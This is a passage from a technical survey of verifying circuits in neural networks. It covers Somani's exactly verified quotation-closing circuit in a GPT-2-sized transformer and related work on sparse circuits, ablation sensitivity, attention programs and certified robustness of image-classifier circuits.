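The proofs so far concern networks and circuits with very few parts. In the second half of *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani attempts the same four checks on the same two tasks in a network the size of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers, 144 attention heads and a residual stream of 768 entries. Instead of using OpenAI's model, Somani trained this one on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, with sparsemax and LeakyReLU in place of the standard components.

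Somani searched the trained network for a small, error-free circuit for quotations but did not find one. Somani then replaced part of the network with a symbolic program and verified the resulting circuit, which training alone had not produced.

### Three rounds of searching

Circuits found in an early pilot made no errors on 128 prompts, but these were only 16 different prompts, each repeated eight times. Somani set that result aside and ran three stricter rounds. Each round used one set of prompts to select a circuit for each task, then tested that circuit once on prompts not used in the selection.

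| Round | Prompts for selection | New test prompts | Quote circuit correct | Bracket circuit correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| B | 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| C | 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

A score of 255 out of 256 is excellent by the usual standards of circuit research, but a single error rules out equivalence. The bracket circuit in round A made no errors on the prompts used to select it, yet it failed on 9 of the new ones.

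After each round, Somani added the test prompts to the selection set and never tested on them again. Anyone who knows which nine prompts a circuit got wrong can look for another circuit that gets those nine right, but success on them then doesn't show how well it will do on unseen prompts. Reusing a test set is misleading even if nobody looks at the individual failures. A circuit that errs on one prompt in 300 has a 43% chance of making no errors on 256 random prompts. If a researcher tries three such circuits with unrelated errors, the chance that at least one makes no errors is about 81%, and the researcher would report that one.

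Before running round C, Somani changed the selection rule because the bracket failures had been narrow. The new rule preferred the circuit with the largest worst-case margin between the two answers and considered the number of edges second. The quote circuit it chose had 17 edges and missed one prompt. The bracket circuit got every prompt right but grew to 340 edges and 158 nodes. A network of this size has only 158 components (144 heads, 12 MLPs, an embedding and an output), so the circuit included all of them and the method no longer isolated a subset. A smaller circuit might also have worked, since the rule put margin ahead of size.

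Both tasks require the same algorithm, which finds the opening symbol and copies its type. The difference in circuit size therefore reflects how this network happened to distribute the two behaviours more than how hard they are.

Rather than run a fourth round, Somani used the 1,280 quote prompts from round C, 640 for each kind of mark, as the declared domain for a different kind of experiment. The goal was to construct a circuit that is exactly right on those prompts, with no held-out test and no claim about any others.

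### Why attention is hard to encode

Even with sparsemax, attention multiplies unknowns by each other, and it does so far more often in a larger network. A head computes how much the last position reads from an earlier one using the dot product of the last position's query vector and the earlier position's key vector. In a network of this size, each vector has 64 entries, so a single score is a sum of 64 products of unknowns. Multiplying the attention weights by value vectors adds more such products.

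Other transformers pose the same difficulty. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, note that such products do not arise in feed-forward networks, and that exact methods cannot yet handle transformers the size of BERT, a language model from 2018. They therefore use approximate bounds, which are quick to compute but loose. For example, if x and y both range from 0 to 1, no linear lower bound on xy is better on average than the constant 0, although the true product averages 0.25. A single attention score adds up 64 such products, and later layers can magnify the resulting error. Huang and colleagues tighten the bounds by tuning them to the property being verified, and verify many cases that earlier methods could not.

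Somani wanted exact answers, and direct encodings of the extracted circuits remained intractable. The alternative was to change the network.

### Removing normalization and installing programs

LayerNorm divides each vector by its own standard deviation. Before searching for circuits, Somani replaced this with division by a fixed number, one place at a time, while continuing to train the network. Dividing by a fixed number is multiplication by a constant, which the next layer's weights can absorb, so no separate normalization step remains. All 25 divisions had been replaced after 3,400 of the 5,000 training updates.

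The loss on OpenWebText rose by 0.0087, which raises perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts text, by under 1%. BandNorm, the solver-friendly replacement from the small experiments, performed much worse, with a loss 0.11 higher than that of the network without normalization. As in the small model, removing normalization also avoids "unknown" results.

The other change concerned attention. The quote circuit that Somani selected contained two heads, head 11 in layer 7 (7.11) and head 0 in layer 9 (9.0). For each head, a search covered short programs that decide where the head attends using only the identities and positions of the tokens. One such program could be "attend to the earlier token that is a quotation mark". A program was accepted only if it preserved the circuit's projected decision on every prompt in the domain.

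A program replaces the head's queries and keys, but the head keeps the matrices that determine what it copies from the positions the program selects. Once those positions are selected, the attention weights are known, so the rest of the head's computation is multiplication by constants.

### Retraining went around the programs

Training the whole network a little longer tended to defeat the purpose of replacing a head, although it is the natural remedy when the replacement disturbs the rest of the network.

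The problem first appeared in the small model, where ordinary training on the task could leave a program in place but irrelevant, because the loss depends only on the answer and other components can learn to supply it. When Somani added pressure for the model to rely on individual programs, the mechanism could move to a new head. The small circuits passed only after training that ablated the programs both individually and together. Even then, Somani sometimes had to extract the circuit again and follow a newly exposed path.

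The same approach did worse in the large network. Two preregistered attempts of 10,000 steps each failed to reach exact agreement. Somani then fixed a bug, added training on the full model's answers and got every prompt right. But ablating both programs together did not change any of the full model's decisions. Adding penalties for succeeding without the programs shrank the margins but still flipped no decisions.

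The network contained a readable program and gave the right answer every time, but it did not need the program for any of those answers. A reader who saw only the final accuracy and the installed programs would have wrongly concluded that it did.

### Freezing everything except the program heads

Somani solved this by training only the parameters that scale or transform the outputs of the two program heads, rather than the whole network. Somani calls this step constrained calibration. Cryptographic hashes taken before and after it confirmed that no parameter outside the two heads had changed.

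This rules out a new bypass by a short argument. Write the model's logits on a prompt x as

F(θ, h_φ(x), x),

where θ stands for the frozen parameters, φ for the adjustable ones, and h_φ(x) for whatever the program heads add to the residual stream. Ablating the programs sets h_φ(x) to zero. With φ₀ as the values before calibration and φ₁ as the values after it,

ablated model after calibration = F(θ, 0, x) = ablated model before calibration.

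Neither φ₀ nor φ₁ appears in the middle expression, so calibration cannot affect what the network does without the programs. This holds for every input, not only the 1,280 in the domain, and the proof needs no solver. Retraining the whole network invalidates the argument because it also changes θ, where the new route can develop.

Counting errors shows whether the full model depends on the programs, which the identity does not establish. With the programs installed but not yet calibrated, the full model got 23 of the 1,280 prompts wrong. After calibration it got none wrong, and with both programs ablated it got 24 wrong, so its decision depends on the programs for exactly 24 prompts.

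Somani tried three versions that differed in how much could be adjusted. The most restricted had two adjustable numbers, one to scale each head's output, and that was enough to correct every answer. This suggests that the programs attended to the right positions and only the strength of the heads' output was wrong. Somani kept the version that also adjusts the matrices that determine what the heads copy, because it had the lowest perplexity of the three, 25.57 compared with 24.67 before the programs were inserted.

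### The three-edge circuit

When Somani extracted the circuit again from the calibrated network, head 9.0 dropped out. What remained was a chain:

embedding → MLP 0 → program head 7.11 → logits.

MLP 0 is the MLP in the first layer. This circuit agrees with the reference program on all 1,280 prompts in the declared domain, and its decision there does not change with the differences declared irrelevant. Each of the three edges has 640 witnesses. The certified radius is at least 0.01515 on every prompt, with a median of 0.0226, so the circuit passes the robustness check at 0.01, the size fixed in advance.

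The whole verification took 66.61 seconds, with no measurable time spent on solver search. For each prompt, the verifier evaluates the circuit in exact fractions instead of rounded decimals. It uses the sign of each LeakyReLU's input to determine which branch applies, and it produces two exact logits. An older version that wrote out all the intermediate constraints took about 494 seconds to encode a single input. At that rate, the full domain would have taken over a week.

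The fast method is enumeration with exact arithmetic, so it is unclear how much the program contributed to the proof. Once the prompt is fixed, queries and keys are fixed numbers, so their products are no longer products of unknowns. Sparsemax on exact fractions gives exact fractions. In principle, then, a verifier could evaluate an ordinary sparsemax head on 1,280 listed prompts in the same way. The program more clearly helps with explanation, because a person can read its rule for where the head attends but can't read such a rule from two large matrices.

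The standard deviations that Somani fixed for normalization ranged from about 0.031 in early layers to 0.303 near the output, so a radius of 0.015 is about a twentieth of the largest. It leaves a real margin for rounding errors, but is small compared with what the rest of the network adds to the stream. It is almost certainly too small to guarantee that the full model agrees with the circuit. Somani instead established that agreement by running both on every prompt.

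### Where the 640 witnesses come from

Exactly half of the domain serves as witnesses for each edge, because cutting any edge makes the circuit give the same answer to every prompt. Cutting the last edge stops all information about the prompt from reaching the logits. Cutting the middle edge leaves the head with only zeros to copy, whichever position the program selects. Cutting the first edge gives MLP 0 the same empty input at every position, so it produces the same vector everywhere and the head copies that vector regardless of where it reads.

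The intact circuit answers with a double mark on 640 prompts and a single mark on the other 640, so a fixed answer of either mark disagrees with it on exactly 640. If the domain had contained 1,000 double-quote prompts and 280 single-quote prompts, each edge would have had either 280 or 1,000 witnesses. The number of witnesses therefore reflects how Somani balanced the prompts and doesn't measure how much each edge matters.

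Edge necessity adds nothing to equivalence for this circuit. Any chain will pass if it gives two different answers when intact and a constant answer when any edge is cut. The test is more informative for circuits with parallel paths. For example, ablating head 9.0 changed no decision, so an edge that only carried its output would have had no witness.

Invariance follows from equivalence, as it did in the small model, so the four verified properties amount to two separate findings, the 1,280 correct decisions and the radii.

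### The backup route

In an audit before installing any programs, Somani zero-ablated heads 7.11 and 9.0 together. The original model still chose the correct mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts (98.1%). Nearly all of the route that bypasses the programs therefore existed before retraining, which only extended it to the remaining 24 prompts.

Head 7.11 looks far more important in the final circuit than in the full model. Inside the circuit, cutting it off changes 640 decisions. In the calibrated full model, ablating it together with head 9.0 changes 24. Both counts are correct, and they differ because the full model has a backup route that is removed in the circuit. The Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit had similar backups.

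Ablating the whole selected circuit, rather than only its two heads, left only 710 correct answers, and always giving the same answer would score 640. The backup route must therefore rely on some part of the selected circuit other than those two heads. The early MLP is a plausible candidate, because a head can copy the type of quotation mark only if an earlier component represents it.

For the 24 prompts, there is good evidence that the full model's answer depends on the programs. For the other 1,256, both routes are available and the audit cannot measure how much each contributes. Somani had planned to require that each program head be individually necessary, but openly dropped this requirement after head 9.0 turned out to be redundant. The stated reason was that calibration should not create a dependence that the frozen network never had. That is sensible, but it makes the final standard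 weaker than the original.

### What the proof covers

Somani notes that the proofs apply only to the calibrated network, on the declared domain, with the two quotation marks as the only candidates. They do not show that the original attention head carried out the program, or that the unmodified network contains a three-edge circuit. The bracket task has no verified circuit at this scale. Perplexity is the only measure of how well the altered network still handles ordinary text, which the proofs do not cover.

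The score of 1,280 out of 1,280 does not predict performance on other prompts, because the same prompts were used to choose the programs, calibrate the heads, extract the circuit and verify it. The solver found a counterexample outside the domain, on a synthetic input left over from earlier experiments with sequences of at most three tokens. Somani kept it on record to mark the limit of the claim.

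The paper summarizes its approach as "we must build the object we can verify". This is a serious concession for anyone who wants to understand an existing model. The approach is more attractive to someone who can alter the model before using it and wants one of its behaviours to depend on a rule that people can inspect.

### Training for small circuits instead

Gao and colleagues also change the network, but during training. After every update, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, and in their sparsest models about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it harder to spread one behaviour over many components. At equal prediction quality, the circuits they extract are about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary networks. Their circuit for telling nested lists from flat ones has 7 nodes and 4 edges in its simplified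 form, whereas Somani's search on an easier bracket task kept every head.

Their quote circuit has the same outline as the verified one, an early MLP followed by a single attention head. Somani presents this as a structural comparison, not as evidence that the two circuits are the same. Some resemblance is expected, because only attention can move information between positions, so any circuit for this task needs at least one head to carry the type of quote mark forward.

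These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability. Gao and colleagues therefore also tried training a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between their internal values. They changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change to the ordinary network, which then became much more likely to close a double quotation with a single mark.

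Their standard for a circuit is looser than equivalence. The extraction method searches for the fewest nodes that keep the average loss on a task down to a target, usually 0.15, which allows some wrong answers. When they ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the network intact, performance collapses. Sparse networks could still have backup routes despite this result. Ablating the whole selected circuit in Somani's network also brought accuracy close to guessing, even though that network had a backup, which appeared only when the heads alone were ablated.

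Testing predictions on the intact model gives better evidence of whether it uses a circuit. The nested-list circuit averages over the text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that unmatched opening brackets in a code comment would make the model close a flat list as if it were nested. The brackets had that effect. They also checked the quote circuit, where the attention head's query seems to be the same for every prompt. Fixing the query at a constant value throughout the training data raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147.

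Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing. Among other things, this test requires the model to perform no worse when an irrelevant component's output is replaced with any value it takes on other text, not only with its average.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reproduced the smaller circuits on most of the tasks tried, but also showed that the extraction method can produce circuits that misrepresent what the model does. One experiment used a nonsense task: continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to have learned this, yet the method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. Choosing which nodes to delete is evidently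 itself a form of training, which can create a behaviour as well as locate one.

In another experiment, Drori selected circuits on sentences with one male and one female name, where the right pronoun must match the first name. A circuit can succeed by finding the first name's gender, or by finding the second's and answering with the opposite. Only the first strategy works on sentences where both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those, but many of the circuits were wrong on nearly all of them. Drori used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation used by Gao and colleagues, but acknowledges that mean ablation might have given more faithful ones.

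Drori also identifies a way normalization can make an incomplete circuit look adequate. In the full model, many components may each push slightly towards the right answer. A circuit that keeps only a few of them pushes weakly, but the final normalization step scales up its small residual, so it still gives a confident answer. When Drori froze the scale at the full model's value, the circuits became much larger. Somani's network avoids this particular problem because it has no normalization, so its scale is fixed for every circuit.

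### Programs for a quarter of the heads

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) replace attention heads with programs on a much larger scale. They show a language model examples of where a head attends and ask it to write a Python function that reproduces the pattern from the text alone. This produced 1,664 programs, one for every head in four models, for about $150.

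A program's score is its overlap with the head's real attention pattern. Each pair of positions has two attention weights, one from the program and one from the head. The overlap is the sum of the smaller weights divided by the sum of the larger ones. If a head puts 0.7 of its attention on one token and 0.3 on another, and the program puts everything on the first, the overlap is 0.7 / 1.3, or about 54%. The median over a model's heads reached 70% on simple children's stories.

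Somani treats overlap as a diagnostic and accepts a program only if its decisions agree exactly with the model's, because different attention patterns can lead to the same answer. A bigger problem for equivalence is that a program can overlap almost perfectly with a head and still miss the one token that determines the answer on a particular prompt.

Hayes and colleagues also tested the programs by substituting them for heads inside the models, starting with the best-matched heads. Replacing a quarter of the heads increased perplexity by as little as 16% on average. Accuracy on six question-answering benchmarks did not fall significantly until they had replaced more than 30–40% of the heads. They conclude that their method almost completely captures what those heads do.

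The paper's own control experiment makes this conclusion look too strong. On the benchmarks, deleting the same heads in the same order did about as well as replacing them with programs, until roughly half of the heads were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Many of the best-matched heads attend mainly to the first token and contribute little, so even an inaccurate program could replace them with little effect. On perplexity, a more sensitive measure, the programs beat deletion at every level tested in GPT-2 and in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

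Somani's quote experiment looks much the same before calibration. With the two programs newly installed, the full model was right on 1,257 prompts, only one more than with both heads deleted.

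## Image-classifier circuits that hold over continuous ranges of input

Every circuit test so far has depended on what the researchers insert in place of the parts they leave out. Somani used zeros, and Wang and colleagues used averages. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* how much such choices can change the result. They identify six: how finely to divide the model; whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths; which values to insert; at which token positions to insert them; whether to damage a normal run or repair an altered one; and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. No two of the seven published studies they compared had made the same set of choices.

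### One circuit, many scores

The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small scored 87% under one particular combination of ablation settings. Wang and colleagues ablated whole attention heads, inserted mean values, and kept each head only at the token positions that the circuit specifies. Miller and colleagues varied these settings. The score fell when they inserted values from single sentences instead of means and when they ablated at every token position, and it rose when they ablated edges instead of heads. With edges and specific token positions, the combination that best matches the published explanation, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit typically preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did.

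Ablating heads and ablating edges give different results because ablating heads leaves every connection between the remaining heads in place, including connections outside the circuit. Variengien, one of the circuit's discoverers, raised this point after the circuit did poorly on a stricter test. In the original test, the Name Mover Heads could still read correct output from earlier heads along routes that the stricter test cut. Variengien concluded that the explanation was weaker than the 87% had suggested, but not weak enough to cast serious doubt on the paper's claims.

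In other models, ablating edges lowers the score. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying repeated text from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. A circuit's accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points when it kept every outgoing connection of the selected components instead of only the selected edges.

The score also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's margin for the right name is 4 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's margins are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average margin by the full model's gives 1.75 / 2.05, or 85%. Dividing sentence by sentence gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. When Miller and colleagues divided first, the indirect-object circuit's score was substantially higher. The middle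 half of the sentence scores covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the full model on average but not on many individual sentences.

Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two other circuits. A circuit for completing Python documentation did much better under edge ablation with means than with values from single prompts. Another circuit, in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, recalls which of three sports a famous athlete plays. When the researchers inserted values from a prompt about another athlete, the circuit's accuracy fell to 0%, compared with the one-third expected from guessing. The other athlete always played a different sport, so the inserted values favored a wrong answer. The original study of that circuit set out to find where the model recalls the fact, not to isolate everything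 the task needs, so this result does not refute it.

### The ablation as part of the question

One response to these results is that different ablations test different things. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer that a compiler built from a known program. At each position, the transformer outputs the proportion of letters so far that are "x". One of its attention heads uses the token positions, which it receives through an edge from the input. Zero ablation removes this information, so the circuit must include the edge. Inserting values from another input of the same form preserves the information, because positions are the same in every input, so the circuit can leave the edge out.

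This had already distorted a comparison of three circuit-finding algorithms. The comparison defined the correct circuit by zero ablation, but the algorithms searched by inserting values from other inputs, or by approximating that, so they seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit to match the search and changed two of the algorithms to work on edges instead of nodes. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

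For the indirect-object task, a circuit tested with zero ablation must contain everything that produces the answer, including whatever makes the model predict a name at all. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so it tests only how the model chooses between names. Both tests are reasonable, and a circuit can do well on one and badly on the other.

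This explains only some of the disagreement. The indirect-object score also rose with the number of sentences used to compute the means, which isn't part of the task's definition. Researchers also still disagree about which values to insert. Gao and colleagues defend mean ablation partly because it leads to more complete circuits than inserting values from another run.

### Agreement throughout a region

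Hadad and colleagues replace single inputs and single inserted values with continuous ranges. Their experiments use image classifiers, where a natural range consists of every image whose pixels each differ from a chosen image's by at most a radius ε. Let Z be one such region, or several regions around several chosen images. A circuit C is input-robust if

for every z in Z, |f_C(z | C̄ = α) − f_M(z)| ≤ δ,

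where f_M is the output of the full model, α again stands for the fixed values outside the circuit, and δ is the tolerance. For a model with several outputs, the difference can be any standard measure of distance between them.

Patching robustness keeps the image fixed and varies the inserted values:

for every α in H(Z), |f_C(x | C̄ = α) − f_M(x)| ≤ δ.

Here x is a chosen image, and H(Z) contains the values that the components outside the circuit take when the full model runs on an image in Z. All the values in one α come from the same run, so the definition does not cover combinations that no single image produces. In effect, this is resample ablation with every image in Z as a source.

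A made-up network with a one-pixel input illustrates the two properties. It has two hidden neurons, h₁ = ReLU(2x) and h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5), and its output is their sum. The chosen image has x = 0.5, and the region runs from 0.4 to 0.6. On the chosen image h₂ outputs 0, so a circuit that keeps only h₁ and sets h₂ to zero matches the full model exactly. At x = 0.6, however, h₂ outputs 0.1, so the circuit's output is too low by 0.1. The circuit is therefore input-robust with a tolerance of 0.1 but not with a tolerance of 0.05, although it passes on the chosen image in both cases.

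The opposite circuit keeps only h₂. At x = 0.5 it computes none of the output, because the full model's value of 1 comes entirely from h₁. With h₁ set to zero, the circuit is off by 1. Patching robustness instead gives h₁ a value between 0.8 and 1.2, taken from some image in the region. The output then stays within 0.2 of the right answer, so the circuit is patching-robust at that tolerance even though h₁, which is outside the circuit, still produces the whole output.

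If the radius were zero, the outside components would keep their normal values, and every circuit would be patching-robust, even an empty one. So patching-robustness over a small region shows that small changes outside the circuit do not matter much, but not that the circuit can produce the behaviour by itself. Hadad and colleagues report that in an experiment requiring both properties at once, one run removed every component of the network because the empty circuit satisfied the test. They left that run out of their results.

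### Joining the model and the circuit into one network

Standard verifiers take one network, a range of inputs and a condition on the output. Input robustness compares two networks, so Hadad and colleagues combine them into one. They place a copy of the model beside the original, connect both to the same input, and fix the copy's components outside the circuit at α. They call this a siamese encoding. For a classifier with ten classes, the combined network has 20 outputs, ten from each half. The verifier must prove that no image in the region makes the outputs of the two halves differ by more than δ.

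Sharing the input makes much tighter bounds possible. In the one-pixel example with the circuit h₁, the full model's output ranges from 0.8 to 1.3 over the region and the circuit's from 0.8 to 1.2. From these ranges alone, the difference could be anywhere between −0.4 and 0.5. With a shared input, the term 2x is the same in both halves and cancels in the subtraction, leaving only h₂, which lies between 0 and 0.1.

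A verifier can use this only if it expresses each output as a function of the input instead of as a range. Hadad and colleagues use α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition that Kaulen and colleagues report. It bounds each neuron's output between two linear functions of its input. In the example, the input to h₂ runs from −0.1 to 0.1, and over that range the ReLU lies on or below the line that rises from 0 to 0.1. As a function of the pixel, this line is 0.5(x − 0.5) + 0.05. Its maximum is 0.1, at x = 0.6, which proves the claim at a tolerance of 0.1.

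In a deeper network, the verifier substitutes such lines layer by layer until it has linear bounds on the final difference in terms of the pixels. The maximum and minimum of a linear function over a box of pixel values are easy to compute. The verifier can adjust the lines to tighten the bounds, and if the bounds are still too loose, it uses branch and bound.

Testing patching robustness requires two inputs. The circuit runs on the chosen image x, and a copy of the full model runs on another image z. Extra wiring copies the values of components outside the circuit from the full model's run into the circuit's run. The verifier lets z vary over the region and holds x fixed, apart from a range of 0.00001 that keeps the computation numerically stable. It compares the circuit's output with the full model's precomputed output on x. Proving both properties together requires a third copy, so that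 the image given to the circuit and the image supplying the outside values can vary independently.

### Circuits for four image networks

For their experiments, Hadad and colleagues trained a network of 34 neurons, including ten outputs, to recognize handwritten digits (MNIST). They took three other small networks from earlier verification research. These are convolutional networks, in which each filter scans an image for one local pattern. One classifies small photographs into ten categories (CIFAR-10), another classifies German traffic signs into 43 (GTSRB), and the third predicts a control value for a taxiing aircraft from a picture of the runway (TaxiNet). Circuits consist of neurons in the MNIST network and filters in the other three.

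For each circuit, the researchers took a batch of three images that the network handled correctly or, for TaxiNet, with little error. In the classification tasks, all three came from the same class. There were 100 batches per network, or 129 for traffic signs. The search starts with the full network and tries to remove one component at a time by setting it to zero. The sampling version accepts a removal if the circuit stays within the tolerance on the three images. The certified version accepts it only if the verifier proves that the circuit stays within the tolerance over the whole region around those images.

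| Network | Components | Sampled circuit: mean size | Sampled circuits robust | Certified circuit: mean size | Mean time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampling search took less than a third of a second on average. All the certified circuits were robust, which is expected because the method makes only removals it can prove safe. Their size is more informative, since the circuits could have stayed nearly as large as the networks if the verifier had been able to prove few removals safe. At these settings, the certified circuits had only about one to three more components than the sampled ones.

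The low robustness of the sampled circuits is not very surprising, because the sampling search tested each circuit on only three undisturbed images, while the verifier checked for any failure in the surrounding regions. A stronger baseline would also test disturbed copies during the search, or try to find the disturbance that most damages the circuit, which takes much less computation than proving that no disturbance makes it fail. Such a search might close much of the gap, but it could not guarantee robustness.

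On MNIST, the certified circuits included an average of 4.1 neurons that were not in the sampled circuits, and left out only 0.8 that were. The certified circuits are therefore mostly the sampled circuits plus some neurons that matter when the image changes slightly, like h₂ in the one-pixel example. Hadad and colleagues examined one added filter in a CIFAR-10 circuit for a picture of a bird. Much of the disturbance that broke the sampled circuit was below the bird. There, the three first-layer filters in both circuits had negative or near-zero outputs, while the added filter had strongly positive ones. Hadad and colleagues suggest that the added filter stabilizes the signal there, but they offer this as an illustration and did not test it by removing that filter alone.

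### Small regions and loose tolerances

The radius was 0.01 for MNIST, 0.015 for CIFAR-10, 0.005 for TaxiNet and 0.001 for traffic signs. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, one step in an ordinary image file is about 0.004, so the region around a traffic sign image would contain no other image that such a file can store. A proof over this region still gives some information about the stability of the network's arithmetic, but it doesn't cover dirt on the sign or a change in the light.

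Certified circuits grow quickly as the input region gets larger. When Hadad and colleagues doubled the radius for TaxiNet to 0.01, the certified circuits kept an average of 7.9 of the 8 filters. At a radius of 0.05 on MNIST, the certified circuits kept an average of 28.8 of 34 neurons, and none of the sampled circuits was robust.

Some of that growth reflects the limits of the verifier, which matter more as the regions grow. The test measures only the logit of the correct class, so the other nine output neurons are always safe to remove, and no circuit needs more than 25 neurons. An average of 28.8 means that the verifier failed to prove that some harmless removals were safe. The search took about 50 seconds per neuron at this radius, and each query had a 45-second limit for branch and bound, so many queries probably ran out of time.

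The tolerance was 2 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 5 for traffic signs. It too applied only to the correct class's logit, so the certificate does not guarantee that the circuit and the full model classify an image the same way. Suppose the full model gives a picture of a 7 a logit of 6 for "7" and 5 for "1". A circuit with logits of 4.5 and 5 would be within the tolerance for "7" but would classify the picture as a "1". The circuit's logit for "1" could also be arbitrarily high, because the tolerance doesn't apply to it.

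It also doesn't guarantee that the circuit can tell a 7 from a 1. All three images in an MNIST batch show the same digit, and the full model's logit for that digit may vary little across those images and the small regions around them. If so, a circuit that output almost the same number for every image could pass.

Hadad and colleagues tried two other measures on MNIST. One requires the winning class to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up, which is closer to what most people would want to know about a classifier. Sampling looks much better under this measure: 73% of the sampled circuits were already robust, with an average of only 5.2 neurons. The certified circuits averaged 12.0 neurons, more than twice as many, which weakens the claim that certification makes circuits only slightly larger. The other measure limits the change in every logit to 4. Only 6% of the sampled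 circuits satisfied it throughout the region, and the certified circuits kept an average of 28.1 of the 34 neurons.

### Letting the outside components vary

To measure patching robustness, Hadad and colleagues compared certified circuits with circuits found by setting components outside the circuit to zero or to their means over 100 training images. They tested all the circuits by setting the outside components to values from throughout a region. They used larger radii than before for every network except the MNIST one, and the same or tighter tolerances.

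| Network | Zero-patched circuits robust | Mean-patched circuits robust | Certified circuit: mean size | Mean time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 17.0 of 34 | 12 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.6 of 72 | 90 minutes |
| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 34.3 of 48 | 48 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.4 of 8 | 3 minutes |

Zeros did better than means on two networks and worse on the other two, so these results don't support a general preference for either. The certified circuits were about the same size as the others, and on MNIST they were two or three neurons smaller. The CIFAR-10 circuits contain 91% of the network's filters, which makes them hardly useful as circuits. They may be this large because the tolerance was only 0.1.

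The CIFAR-10 percentages are also uncertain. Hadad and colleagues excluded batches in which the verifier could not decide whether a zero- or mean-patched circuit was robust. This removed 31% of the CIFAR-10 batches and up to 12% for the other networks. The reported 46.4% is 32 robust circuits out of the 69 remaining batches. The figure for all 100 could be from 32% to 63%, depending on the excluded cases. In the experiments on input robustness, the same rule excluded at most 5% of batches for any network.

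When the radius for MNIST rose from 0.005 to 0.05, the certified circuits grew from 11.3 neurons to 23.2. This fits the example with h₂. In a small region, components outside the circuit keep nearly their normal values and can still contribute to the output as usual, so the search can leave more of them out.

Patching robustness only partly addresses the concern raised by Miller and colleagues. An investigator no longer has to defend one inserted value, but still has to choose the region that supplies the values, and that choice also determines what is being tested. Replacing 1973 with 1901 in a sentence about the dates of a war removes information that the answer depends on, whereas replacing a picture of a 7 with an almost identical picture of the same 7 removes very little. Regions wide enough to include other digits would make the test more demanding, but the verifier would have far more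 to prove. The input-robustness results avoid this problem by setting components outside the circuit to zero, so they depend on the choice of zero instead.

None of these certificates specifies what algorithm the circuit computes. Somani's quote-closing circuit can be compared with a reference program and found to compute something else. The circuits here are compared only with the full model's output, so a circuit can pass even if nobody understands what its filters do. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) adds that such methods certify the behaviour of the circuit they find without establishing that it is the only correct one. On MNIST, the method produced a separate circuit for each of ten batches per digit, so it gives ten circuits for the digit 7 instead of one account of how the network recognizes it.

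### The same idea in language models

The image networks are tiny by current standards, and each added copy in a paired encoding increases the computation needed for verification. One way to handle larger models is to compare single layers. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this for the replacement networks that researchers train to make language models easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the residual stream from a small number of active features, which researchers then label with their apparent meanings. A transcoder does the same for the output of an MLP. Ladner and Althoff test input robustness for these replacement networks instead of for circuits. They run the original layer and its replacement on the same input, subtract one output from the other, and use a verifier to bound the difference over a region of inputs.

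For a sparse autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff proved that every entry of the reconstruction was off by less than 1. An error near 1 would still be large, because rewording the sentence changed the residual stream by similar amounts. The proven bounds were larger at later layers. Loose bounds cannot fully explain this, since the errors found by searching for bad inputs grew as well. Retraining the layer-6 autoencoder to keep the reconstruction error small throughout a region cut the proven bound by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20.

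They have not yet combined the proofs for each layer into one for the whole model. That would require the range of outputs proved for each layer to fit inside the range of inputs assumed for the next. The assumed ranges are still too small, by a factor of about five at layer 6 for the autoencoder. These ranges also come from values observed on sampled rewordings, so another rewording could produce values outside them.

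*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* tests individual attention heads, including two from the indirect-object circuit, over continuous regions of input. Wang and colleagues had classified heads 0.1 and 0.10 of GPT-2 small as Duplicate Token Heads, which detect that a name has occurred before. The study tried to prove that each head would still attend most strongly to the same token if every entry of the token embeddings changed by up to 0.0005. The proof succeeded on all 60 test sentences for head 0.10 but on only one for head 0.1.

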